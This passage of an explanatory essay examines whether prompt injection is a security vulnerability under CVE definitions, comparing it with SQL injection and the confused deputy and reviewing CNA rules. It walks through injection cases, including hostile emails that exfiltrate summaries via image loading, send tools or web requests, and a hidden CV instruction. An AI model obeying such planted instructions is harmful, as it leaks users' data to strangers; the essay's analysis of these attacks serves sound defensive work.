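# What counts as a security vulnerability in systems built on learned models

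## What a vulnerability is, and the parts of a system built on a learned model

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm, or to get around the rules about who may read, change or do what. When a supplier accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability, customers expect a warning and a repair. Everyone else needs a common way to refer to the flaw. The idea developed around programs that people write by hand, where an investigator can usually point to the mistaken line. A learned model's behaviour comes from parameters, often billions of numbers, that a training process fitted to data, so there is no such line to point to. The best-known learned models are large language models, which produce text, and companies now build them into software that reads mail, searches documents and carries out actions. An outsider can sometimes change what that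 software does just by writing a sentence that reaches the model. Security specialists disagree about whether such a sentence exploits a vulnerability and, if it does, where in the product the vulnerability lies.

### The CVE definition

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international programme, keeps much of the public record of individual flaws and gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the organisations that assign those identifiers, repeat the definition in the programme's glossary. A vulnerability is an instance of at least one weakness in a product, which someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the definition adds "a set of conditions or behaviors" that permits "the violation of an explicit or implicit security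 policy".

The first half requires a weakness and a harm that someone can cause through it. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches people with no right to it, integrity when data or behaviour changes without authority, and availability when the product stops working for those who need it. The second half requires only a rule and some way of breaking it, and mentions neither a flaw nor damage. The rule need not be written down. Hardly anyone writes, for example, that a stranger may not empty a user's mailbox. The *CWE Glossary*, from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of weaknesses, defines a security policy as the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources for a product in operation, and adds that the policy is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions.

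The two halves of the definition usually cover the same flaws, but not always. An administrator who deletes a database with their own access rights destroys availability without violating any policy. A customer who gets past the limit on a free account violates a policy, though no secret leaks and the service keeps running. The semicolon leaves unclear whether the second half restates the first or adds to it. However, the CVE Program's examples of a security impact end with "another violation of security policy", which suggests that a policy violation is the general case and the three harms are common forms of it.

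CVE's official wording has included security policy, dropped it and later restored it. In August 1999 CVE's Editorial Board wrote of "universal vulnerabilities", problems that normally count as vulnerabilities under all reasonable security policies. By March 2021 the CVE Program's glossary mentioned only a flaw, a weakness behind it and a harm. The present two-part text was in force by August 2024, when the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) took effect. Its second half matches the definition in *Vulnerability*, published by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. CERT/CC counts design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the possible causes, alongside software defects. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, on the website of the US government's vulnerability database, still carries an older CVE wording that places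 the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes repair as mostly coding changes.

The difference matters a lot for learned models. A weakness in a product whose code does exactly what its programmers intended fits the older wording badly, but it can fit the current wording if someone can state the policy that the attacker broke.

### One conventional flaw, from cause to repair

SQL injection illustrates these terms in conventional software. Programs use SQL to query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue's entry for this weakness, describes a program that lets a logged-in user search for items by name and should return only items which that user owns. The program builds its query by joining a fixed opening string, the user's name, and whatever the user typed into the search box. Instead of an item name, somebody types a fragment of SQL containing a quotation mark that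 ends the name early and a condition that is always true. The database receives one string, interprets all of it as SQL, and returns every item in the table, regardless of owner.

MITRE marks four points along this path. Input enters the program at the interaction point. At the crossover point, a check that should have caught the dangerous characters misses them. The program sends the finished string to the database at the trigger point, and the database executes it at the activation point. An investigator with the source code can locate all four points.

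The *weakness* here is a type of flaw that can occur in any number of products, the failure to neutralise characters that have a special meaning in SQL. The *vulnerability* is the instance of it in this search page. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, makes the same distinction. The type has a CWE number, and the specific flaw in a specific product receives a CVE identifier once it is public. An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to use the flaw, and an *exploit* is the input or program that makes the attempt succeed. One exploit can work against many vulnerabilities that share a weakness. In 2008, according to MITRE, a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers running many different programs.

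*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines *risk* as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. The faulty search page carries a small risk if its database account can read only a public price list, and a large one if the account can delete everything. MITRE therefore advises developers to give each account the fewest privileges that its task needs. This reduces the damage an attacker can do but doesn't remove the vulnerability. The distinction between risk and vulnerability matters here because many protections for language models also work by limiting damage.

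Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by removing the flaw itself. The program sends the database a statement with placeholders, such as `SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?`, and supplies the values separately, so nothing in a value can change the structure of the query. If someone types a quotation mark into the search box, the database treats it as part of an item name and finds no match. Filtering out suspicious characters is less effective, because attackers find ways past the filter and it can block legitimate names like O'Reilly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the point that parameterised queries address the confusion of data and instructions at its root. A reviewer can confirm the fix by reading the code.

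### How a language model continues a text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's parameters and the sequence so far determine the probability of each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, often with a little randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds. Because of the randomness, the same input can produce different replies.

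The software joins the parts of a conversation into one sequence before the model processes it. It puts markers, called role tags, around each part to show whether the text came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model. The model's makers train it on tagged conversations so that it learns to give the developer's and the user's words more weight as instructions than, say, the contents of a web page.

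Training gives the tags influence over the model but doesn't make them a barrier. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests this is because tags and style always go together in the training data. User text sits inside user tags and also sounds like a person asking for something, so a model can learn to rely on either cue. To separate the two cues, the paper placed ordinary web text inside different tags, keeping all else constant, and built probes that measure which role the model's internal state assigns to a piece of text. When tag and style conflicted, the assigned role mostly followed the style.

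So a language model's input has no counterpart to the question mark in a parameterised query, which marks a slot whose contents the database can only treat as data. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. How much further the comparison with SQL injection holds is disputed.

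### An email assistant, part by part

Attackers manipulate a model's output for what it lets them do, which depends on what the developer has connected to the model. An assistant that handles an office worker's email has most of the usual connections.

The sequence begins with the **developer prompt**, also called the system prompt, which describes the assistant's job and its limits in ordinary prose. Only the developer can write it. By design it has the highest authority of any text in the sequence, but that authority depends on training and isn't enforced the way an operating system enforces a file permission. The prompt is also not a safe place for secrets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that others may recover, because a leaked prompt does little harm if it holds general guidance and much more if it holds a password.

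The **user's request** comes next. The worker writes it, and it carries the worker's authority. That authority covers this mailbox, within the developer's limits, but not a colleague's mailbox.

To answer a question about last week's mail, the assistant relies on **retrieval**, the step in which software finds relevant messages and adds them to the sequence. Anyone who knows the worker's address can write to this part of the input. A stranger's message is intended to have no authority, so it is untrusted input, meaning content from someone who has no right to direct the system. It can still influence the assistant, because a summary has to change when the message changes, and the worker may well ask the assistant to "deal with" whatever a client has requested. The retrieval software also has its own reading rights. If they are wider than the worker's, the worker may receive documents that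 belong to others even though the model itself is safe, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note. That would be a conventional access-control mistake.

A model can only produce text. To let it send an email, the developer sets up ordinary code that acts when the model writes text in a certain format, naming a **tool** and filling in its details. The developer or an outside supplier writes the tools and their descriptions. The model's output supplies the recipient and the message, so anyone whose words influence the model has some influence over those too. The tool's result then goes back into the sequence, and the cycle repeats. A system in which a model chooses and carries out actions this way is an agent. A tool has real authority, usually through the worker's own login. Tool authorisation is the set of rules on which actions the model may trigger, with whose permissions and whose approval. Bad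 rules can produce what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into acting for them. David C passes on a simple remedy from an online exchange between two developers, who suggest that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant under this rule could not send mail while summarising letters from strangers, which would make it safer but much less useful.

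**Memory** is information that the system stores and returns to the model in later sessions, such as the worker's preferred tone or a manager's name. The worker can add to it deliberately. In many designs the model's output can also be saved to memory, so when the model summarizes a message, the sender's words may be stored too. When the system returns those words to the model weeks later, they no longer look like a stranger's. They appear as background knowledge about the worker, with close to the worker's own authority.

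**Orchestration** is the conventional code, written by the developer, that assembles the sequence, calls the model, recognises tool requests in the output and runs them. In larger systems it also passes tasks between several models, so one model's output, including anything carried over from a stranger's email, becomes another model's instructions. Orchestration code typically holds the credentials for every tool. In it, the developer also sets which decisions are determined by the model's output, which are determined by fixed code, and which require a person's approval.

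The last part is the **software that displays the output**. It shows text that the model writes and that anyone whose data reaches the model can indirectly influence. A chat window or browser may turn that text into working links, formatting and images. The software runs inside the worker's logged-in session and can contact other servers, if only to fetch an image, so it has authority that is easy to overlook. NIST includes output handling among the common practices that attacks exploit, since an application may put the model's text straight into a web page, or build a command from it and run that command without human supervision.

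### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model departs from what the developer or the user asked. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. If the worker's employer has set up the assistant never to send files outside the company, and the worker finds a phrasing that gets it to send one, the employer is the victim. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the system reads, and the attacker may never have used the system. David C gives the example of recruiting software that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model scores the application accordingly.

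A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its maker's rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. It breaks a rule about what the model may write, but it doesn't give the user access to anyone else's data.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, says an attack counts as one only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text, a test quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model. Others draw the boundary less sharply. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or its goal. Most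 of the overlap goes away if prompt injection means a route into the model and jailbreaking means a result. A hostile email could then use prompt injection to jailbreak a model. For classifying flaws, it matters more who the attacker is and whose rule is broken.

### Where the usual test runs into trouble

Suppose a stranger's email contains a sentence meant for the assistant. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant writes it but also forwards a confidential contract to the stranger. The loss of confidentiality is the harm described in the first half of the CVE definition, but the weakness is harder to find. The mail server received a valid request under the worker's own login. The orchestration code ran a well-formed tool call, as its author intended, and the model produced a probable continuation of its input, as it always does. None of these steps involves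 a failed check like the one in the search page.

One investigator might blame the model for giving a stranger's words the same weight as the worker's. Another might blame the developer for connecting a sending tool to a program that reads strangers' mail, or for leaving out an approval step. This matters because the company that trained the model is often not the one that built the assistant, and each would have to fix something different. Without the sending tool, the same email may do nothing worse than produce a flattering summary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

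The policy is also hard to define. The obvious implicit rule is that strangers may not direct the assistant, but the assistant exists to respond to what strangers write, and its code does not distinguish responding to text from obeying it. When a stranger's text steers the model, it is therefore unclear which part has failed and which policy the sender has broken.

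## The argument over whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

In November 2025, two friends who work in security published opposing views on whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability. Joseph Thacker, who earns bug bounties by reporting flaws in companies' products, used to consider it one but changed his mind. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he argues that injection is usually just the way an attacker's instructions reach the model, and that the vulnerability is whatever the system then lets the model's output do. By his estimate, this is true around 95% of the time. Daniel Miessler, who had already debated the point with him, replied that injection is a vulnerability even if everyone has to live with it.

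### One kind of attack, three bugs

Thacker bases his examples on kinds of bugs he has found himself, but sets them in an imaginary application that lets people chat with a model about their email. In each one, a stranger sends the user a message containing instructions for the model. The leak happens later, when the user asks for a summary.

| Cause | Harm | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The application automatically loads any image that the model's text links to | The user's browser sends the summary, which may include a login code, to the attacker's server | Ask the user before loading anything from outside, or load images only from a short list of trusted sites |
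| The assistant can send email without asking | The assistant emails the summary to the attacker | Make the user approve every outgoing message |
| The assistant can request any web address that the model writes | The request itself carries the summary to the attacker's server | Remove web access; failing that, ask the user before each request, or allow only addresses that the user supplied |

The three hostile emails would look much alike, but a developer who blocks the images has not fixed the sending tool. Thacker complains that companies often close such reports as duplicates because they all have "prompt injection" in the title. The finder then loses a reward, and the company may leave a bug unfixed. He wants reports to name the actual bug, such as unauthorised email sending.

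A flaw in Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, fits his account well. Claude has a tool for fetching web pages, which Anthropic had restricted to addresses that the user typed or that a companion search tool returned. In July 2026 Willison described a gap in this restriction that Ayush Paul had found. The tool would also follow links inside pages it had already fetched, and Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing that permission from the tool's rules, which required no change to the model.

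For each of his bugs, Thacker offers at least one fix that depends on a person's approval, and these fixes are less solid. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 and Willison discusses, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

The idea of a root cause also has a problem. The image leak needs both a model that follows a stranger's instructions and an application that loads images unasked. Removing either stops the leak, so neither is the deeper cause. Thacker picks the image loading because a developer can repair it today. That is a sensible way to assign work, but it makes whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability depend on what else in the system someone could fix. He makes an exception for a model that reviews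 security logs. That model is susceptible in the same way as the email assistant, but he accepts the word "vulnerability" there because he sees no other control to add. His 95% figure is an impression rather than a count, and it will probably fall as companies hand more decisions to models.

### A risk that someone has to accept

Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, fairly presents Thacker's view that prompt injection is only a means of delivering an attack, but rejects it. He illustrates that view by comparing injection to a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. The poison is the attack, and the vulnerability is the plants' susceptibility to it.

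Miessler's favourite comparison is the Pope, who has to walk into crowds. Miessler counts that closeness as a vulnerability even though the Pope accepts it as part of the job. Applications that take in human language carry a similar risk, and he thinks their owners should record it like any other. Someone might object that closeness is only exposure, and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or missing bulletproof glass. Miessler answers that calling it a vulnerability keeps people looking for alternatives. The Pope's staff might consider a body double, and engineers might try signed instructions or hardware that separates instructions from data.

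The fact that strangers can send text to a model is a good reason to keep working on prompt injection, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, an email address would be a vulnerability because strangers can write to it. The CVE definition requires a weakness in a product, and being reachable by strangers isn't a weakness.

His better argument is an analogy to SQL injection. Everyone calls that a vulnerability, he writes, because the database can't distinguish query structure from user-supplied data. A model has the same trouble distinguishing instructions from data, so prompt injection should be called a vulnerability too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also groups prompt injection with SQL injection, as the newest case of a failure that recurs wherever control and data share one channel.

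However, the precedent supports Miessler less than he supposes. CWE-89, the entry he cites, describes a weakness, not a vulnerability. SQL injection is also the fault of the application that puts a stranger's text into a query, and no one blames the database for running that query. By the same reasoning, the flaw in the email assistant would be in the application that mixes strangers' mail with the worker's instructions and then acts on the result, which is close to where Thacker puts it.

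The comparison fails when it comes to the fix, as Miessler concedes in a note. The careless web developer could have used a parameterised query, but models have no equivalent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* attributes this to natural language, which has no grammar for keeping instructions and data apart. So however careful the developer of an email assistant is, they have no safe way to pass a stranger's message to the model.

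### Calling it a weakness instead

Another option is to classify prompt injection as a weakness rather than a vulnerability, mostly for administrative reasons. Risk managers in large organisations work from lists of open vulnerabilities and expect each one to be patched. An entry recording that a model can't reliably tell a stranger's words from the user's would never be closed. Everyone might learn to ignore it, or the supplier might block one phrasing and mark the entry as fixed, and customers would believe they were safe.

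OpenAI has argued similarly that model security issues are a poor fit for its bounty programme because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The explanation is quoted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies. NVIDIA has made a related case against giving CVE identifiers to models.

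This seems half right, since prompt injection in general is a type of flaw that many products share. But that doesn't settle whether the flaw in a particular assistant is a vulnerability when a stranger can exploit it. The CVE definition doesn't mention whether a flaw can be fixed. It requires that someone can exploit the flaw, and in Thacker's three examples someone can.

Leaving out entries for prompt injection can also mislead risk managers. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which hidden instructions in one document can copy themselves into others. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but at the time of his post no mitigation covered the full class of attack. An organisation that drafts its contracts in Word would surely want to know about this attack even without a patch. An entry that never closes is a nuisance to risk managers, but they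 have nothing to act on without one.

### The confused deputy

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability but thinks comparing it to SQL injection is dangerous. He worries that developers who hear the comparison may look for something like a parameterised query, or buy a product that promises to stop injection, and then build as though the problem had gone away. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers now put models into most applications without designing for prompt injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

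The phrase "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file to receive the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

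Hardy then asks who was to blame, which is hard to say. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't just check for the billing file by name, because there were other sensitive files and new ones would appear. The code was correct until somebody granted the compiler the extra permission. Hardy argues that the fundamental problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority. It wrote statistics with Tymshare's authority and debugging output with the user's, but had no way to specify which one to use.

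Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and authority over things other than files had to be handled separately. Hardy's preferred remedy is the *capability*, a token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file cannot hand over a capability for it, so the trick fails without anyone checking a file name.

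This remedy has gaps even in ordinary programs. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk defined what it means for a program in a small language they built to be free of such attacks, and proved that capabilities don't guarantee this. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the target, as Tymshare's user did. They can miss attacks that designate it implicitly, for example by supplying a number that the deputy uses to choose among its own files. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs under which capabilities stop every attack, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They also proved that a system can prevent the attacks by tracking provenance, which means recording whose data influenced each value.

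Both remedies are harder to apply to a language model. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model processes the worker's request and the stranger's email together, and no line of code marks where it stops acting for one and starts acting for the other. The stranger doesn't need to supply a capability, because the email can influence how the model uses the ones it already has. Provenance tracking is difficult because any word of the output might depend on the stranger's message once it is in the input. A strict tracker would have to treat the whole reply as the stranger's and forbid every privileged action that follows from it.

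Capabilities still limit the damage. If an assistant's only sending capability is to reply within one conversation, it can't forward a contract to an outsider even if the model badly misjudges an email, though it can still send a foolish reply in that conversation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that delegate work to other agents. It binds capabilities to a purpose and limits the delegated authority for cases where an agent has already read hostile text.

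David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider leaving models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The advice seems sound, though the word "inherently" slightly overstates what his argument proves. A model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so its design doesn't guarantee that it will keep them apart. Only testing can show how often a well-trained model confuses them.

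### Judging by outcome or by mechanism

Piao and colleagues describe a wider split behind these positions. On an outcome-based view, a command that leaks sensitive data exploits a vulnerability whether it works through SQL or a language model, because the broken security property is what matters. No new category is needed. The opposing view is that attacks on learned models exploit rules that a program inferred from data, which traditional threat models never covered, so the flaws need their own definitions and policies. Piao and colleagues think most vendors take the outcome-based view, since 82% have no disclosure policy specific to AI. This is weak evidence, because some of those vendors may not have considered the matter.

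An incident from August 2026 shows the appeal of judging by outcome. Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection researcher, found a way to get Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code, and Willison first classified it as prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a hostile instruction. It had run ordinary-looking code in a folder that contained a hostile file. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment" attack. Anyone who puts prompt injection in a special category now needs another category for this attack, although the outcome for the user, whose computer ran the attacker's code, is the same under either name.

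The outcome-based view is harder to apply when the same action could be either a breach or exactly what the user wanted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Paying is right only if the head did approve it. The email needn't contain a hidden command, so perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't help. An assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals. This challenges both Miessler and David C, who trace the problem to the mixing of instructions and data.

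Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prefer to describe prompt injection as a violation of *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. An attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of these, for example by claiming an approval that nobody gave. The action the attacker wants would be proper if the claim were true.

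They argue from this that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Two situations can look identical to the agent even after it has made every available check. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay the refund with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

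The argument depends on whether such pairs of situations exist, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge their theorem doesn't establish. Checking a digital signature, looking in the approvals database or asking the user could each distinguish the real approval from the invented one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts and each check covers only some of them.

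People can be tricked in the same way. When a clerk pays a forged invoice, an auditor is more likely to ask why one clerk could approve the payment alone than to look for a defect in the clerk. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which means an attack that works by deceiving people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. If that is right, the way organisations control fraud may already provide the special category that learned behaviour needs.

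### The verbal dispute and the real one

Much of the argument is about words, because "prompt injection" can mean either the attack or the weakness that makes it work. Specialists switch freely between the two senses. Willison calls it "a security attack" on his page of posts about the subject and "a class of security vulnerabilities" in *Prompt injection*, an index to a series of his articles. Microsoft (2025) describes the indirect kind as an adversarial technique that could lead to various security impacts, which is close to Thacker's position, though Thacker admits in his opening lines that injection can be a vulnerability. Miessler agrees with Thacker that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact. For any of the three email bugs, both would presumably tell the developer to make the same repair.

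Agreeing on terms leaves open whether a flaw without a complete fix can be a vulnerability. There is little doubt that prompt injection lacks a complete fix. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security foundation, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

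Defences have still improved a great deal. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using 72 scenarios of indirect injection that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in its coding agent's automatic mode. This is impressive, but it is a different kind of assurance from that of a parameterised query, against which repeated attempts don't help. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, no successes in 720 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 240, which may be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

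The lack of a complete fix seems a poor reason not to call prompt injection a vulnerability. When people call it unfixable, they nearly always mean that it can't be fixed without removing features from the product. Thacker's safest repair for the web-request bug is to remove web access, which any developer can do if they accept a less useful assistant. Piao and colleagues also point out that foundational research finds conventional computers too complex to make completely secure, yet people still record those computers' flaws individually.

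The harder question is whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the design of the system around it. Some evidence suggests it belongs to the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that the degree to which a model misjudges a text's source predicts, before the model produces any output, whether an attack will succeed. That looks like a defect that could be measured and reduced. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, cites a benchmark in which models faced hostile text presented as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%.

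Mellafe Zuvic nevertheless locates the flaw in the design of the software around the model. He assumes that an attacker already controls the model's output and asks what that software does next. He audited three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer decide which tools the agent has, but by default none checks whether anybody authorised a particular call, including its amount or account number. In his demonstration, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's because the request was correctly formatted. He calls this a classic confused deputy.

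His remedy is fixed code that checks each call against limits and approved accounts, which the operator sets and the model can't alter. It refused the payout change. It also refused all 29 unauthorised attempts in a run where an attacking model could read the reasons for earlier refusals and try again. In an early version, a value that wasn't a number could pass the check on payment amounts. Mellafe Zuvic found the faulty comparison and corrected it, as a programmer would with any conventional bug.

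He claims no CVE identifier for the gap in the toolkits, because their documented design leaves this checking to the developer who builds on them. That makes some sense, since neither the toolkit's makers nor the model's makers can know which bank accounts a merchant trusts. Only the business that runs the agent can say which accounts to allow, even if somebody else has to supply the code that enforces the rule.

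## How the CVE rules apply to models and to the software around them

The organisations that assign CVE identifiers have to decide on individual reports even if Thacker and Miessler never agree on what "vulnerability" means. They follow rules that the CVE Program wrote for every kind of product. None of these rules mentions prompt injection, but several are relevant to questions that the argument left open.

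### How a flaw gets an identifier

Each of these organisations is a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA. There were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). MITRE manages the programme, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, oversees it. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover only their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties.

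Under the CVE Program's rules, anyone who wants an identifier must first go to the CNA whose scope fits the product best, which is usually the supplier. That CNA decides whether the report describes one vulnerability, several, or none. It should then assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence, the product is within its scope, and somebody has published the flaw or probably will. The record must name a product, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to at least one public source.

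The supplier can refuse to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root, which is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, makes the decision. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. If the flaw isn't public yet and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute procedure.

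So the maker of an AI product is often the first to decide whether that product has a vulnerability, which is a conflict of interest. Two rules offset this a little. Other CNAs should agree when a supplier finds a vulnerability in its own product, but there is no matching rule for when it finds none. And a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss what the CVE Program calls a "Vulnerability-like" issue.

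### The rules that matter most for models

Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules took effect in August 2024. Version 4.1.0 followed in May 2025, and version 4.2.0 has been in force since 25 August 2026. Four of the eight rules most relevant to learned models now have different numbers.

| Subject | Number in 4.0 | Number in 4.2.0 | Instruction to CNAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with no security impact | 4.1.2 | 4.1.2 | Should not find a vulnerability |
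| Insecure default settings | 4.1.4 | 4.1.3 | Should find a vulnerability, with exceptions |
| Getting past a detector | 4.1.7 | 4.1.6 | Should not find a vulnerability, with exceptions |
| Product that someone has modified to be malicious | 4.1.9 | 4.1.8 | May find a vulnerability |
| Flaws that a supplier can fix independently | 4.1.10 | 4.1.9 | Should consider this when counting vulnerabilities |
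| Changed circumstances | 4.1.13 | 4.1.13 | May find a new vulnerability |
| Type of technology, such as AI | 4.2.3 | 4.2.3 | Must not make this the sole basis for deciding on assignment |
| No fix available | 4.2.7 | 4.2.7 | Should assign an identifier anyway |

In the CVE rules, "must" marks a requirement for CNAs, "should" a recommendation, and "may" an option. Only the rule about technology is a requirement, and it only stops a CNA from deciding whether to assign a CVE ID based solely on the type of technology. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) describe the rules as agnostic to the type of technology, but add that a CNA still has discretion over what it assigns CVE IDs to.

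The rule on defaults was a single sentence in 2024 and is now much longer. CNAs should find a vulnerability if a default setting directly enables exploitation, or if it causes surprising behaviour that the supplier has documented poorly. They may excuse a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. These clauses can conflict, as they do for the agent toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited. The toolkits don't check by default whether anybody authorised a payment, which enables exploitation fairly directly, but their makers had documented that developers must add the check. A CNA could defend either finding a vulnerability or excusing the default, although a default in such new software probably isn't widely known.

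In 2024, the CVE Program's rule on detectors made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails to do so. The current text drops that example. It covers "inherently imperfect" detection and mitigation techniques, with exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. Many suppliers put a filter in front of a model to catch hostile instructions. Under the current rule, an attacker who rewords a sentence until the filter misses it has usually not found a vulnerability in the filter. A CNA might reasonably treat a model's trained resistance to prompt injection as another imperfect mitigation, though the rule doesn't mention models.

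The examples of changed circumstances are older than language models. Faster computers made some cryptographic algorithms insecure, and people stopped tolerating protocols that send data unencrypted. The same reasoning could apply to a chat window that loads any image its text links to. Loading images was a fairly harmless convenience while only the user's contacts wrote the text, but it became a way to leak data once the text could come from a model that reads strangers' mail.

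### A document assistant that leaks a file

In an invented case, a software company sells an assistant that searches a customer's documents and reads web pages. The assistant uses a model that the company rents from another firm. An employee at one customer asks the assistant to compare a draft contract with the terms on a public web page. Somebody has hidden instructions in the page, and the assistant follows them and sends the contract to an outside server, through a web tool that needs no approval by default.

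The CNA would first check that the product is publicly available. This assistant is on sale, so it qualifies. It would qualify even if it ran only on the supplier's servers, and its record would then carry a tag for hosted services. If the customer had built the assistant for its own staff, the CNA should not assign an identifier, however bad the leak was.

The security impact is easy to establish, because an outsider now has the contract. If the page had only persuaded the assistant to write a flattering comparison, the CNA would probably find no security impact, even though the model had followed a stranger's instructions in the same way. The CNA also needs a policy that the attacker broke, and it can use the simple rule that a web page's author may not read the customer's files. A ban on strangers directing the assistant would be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide whether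 the model was obeying the page or just responding to it. A rule about access won't settle every case, such as whether the agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund case should have paid.

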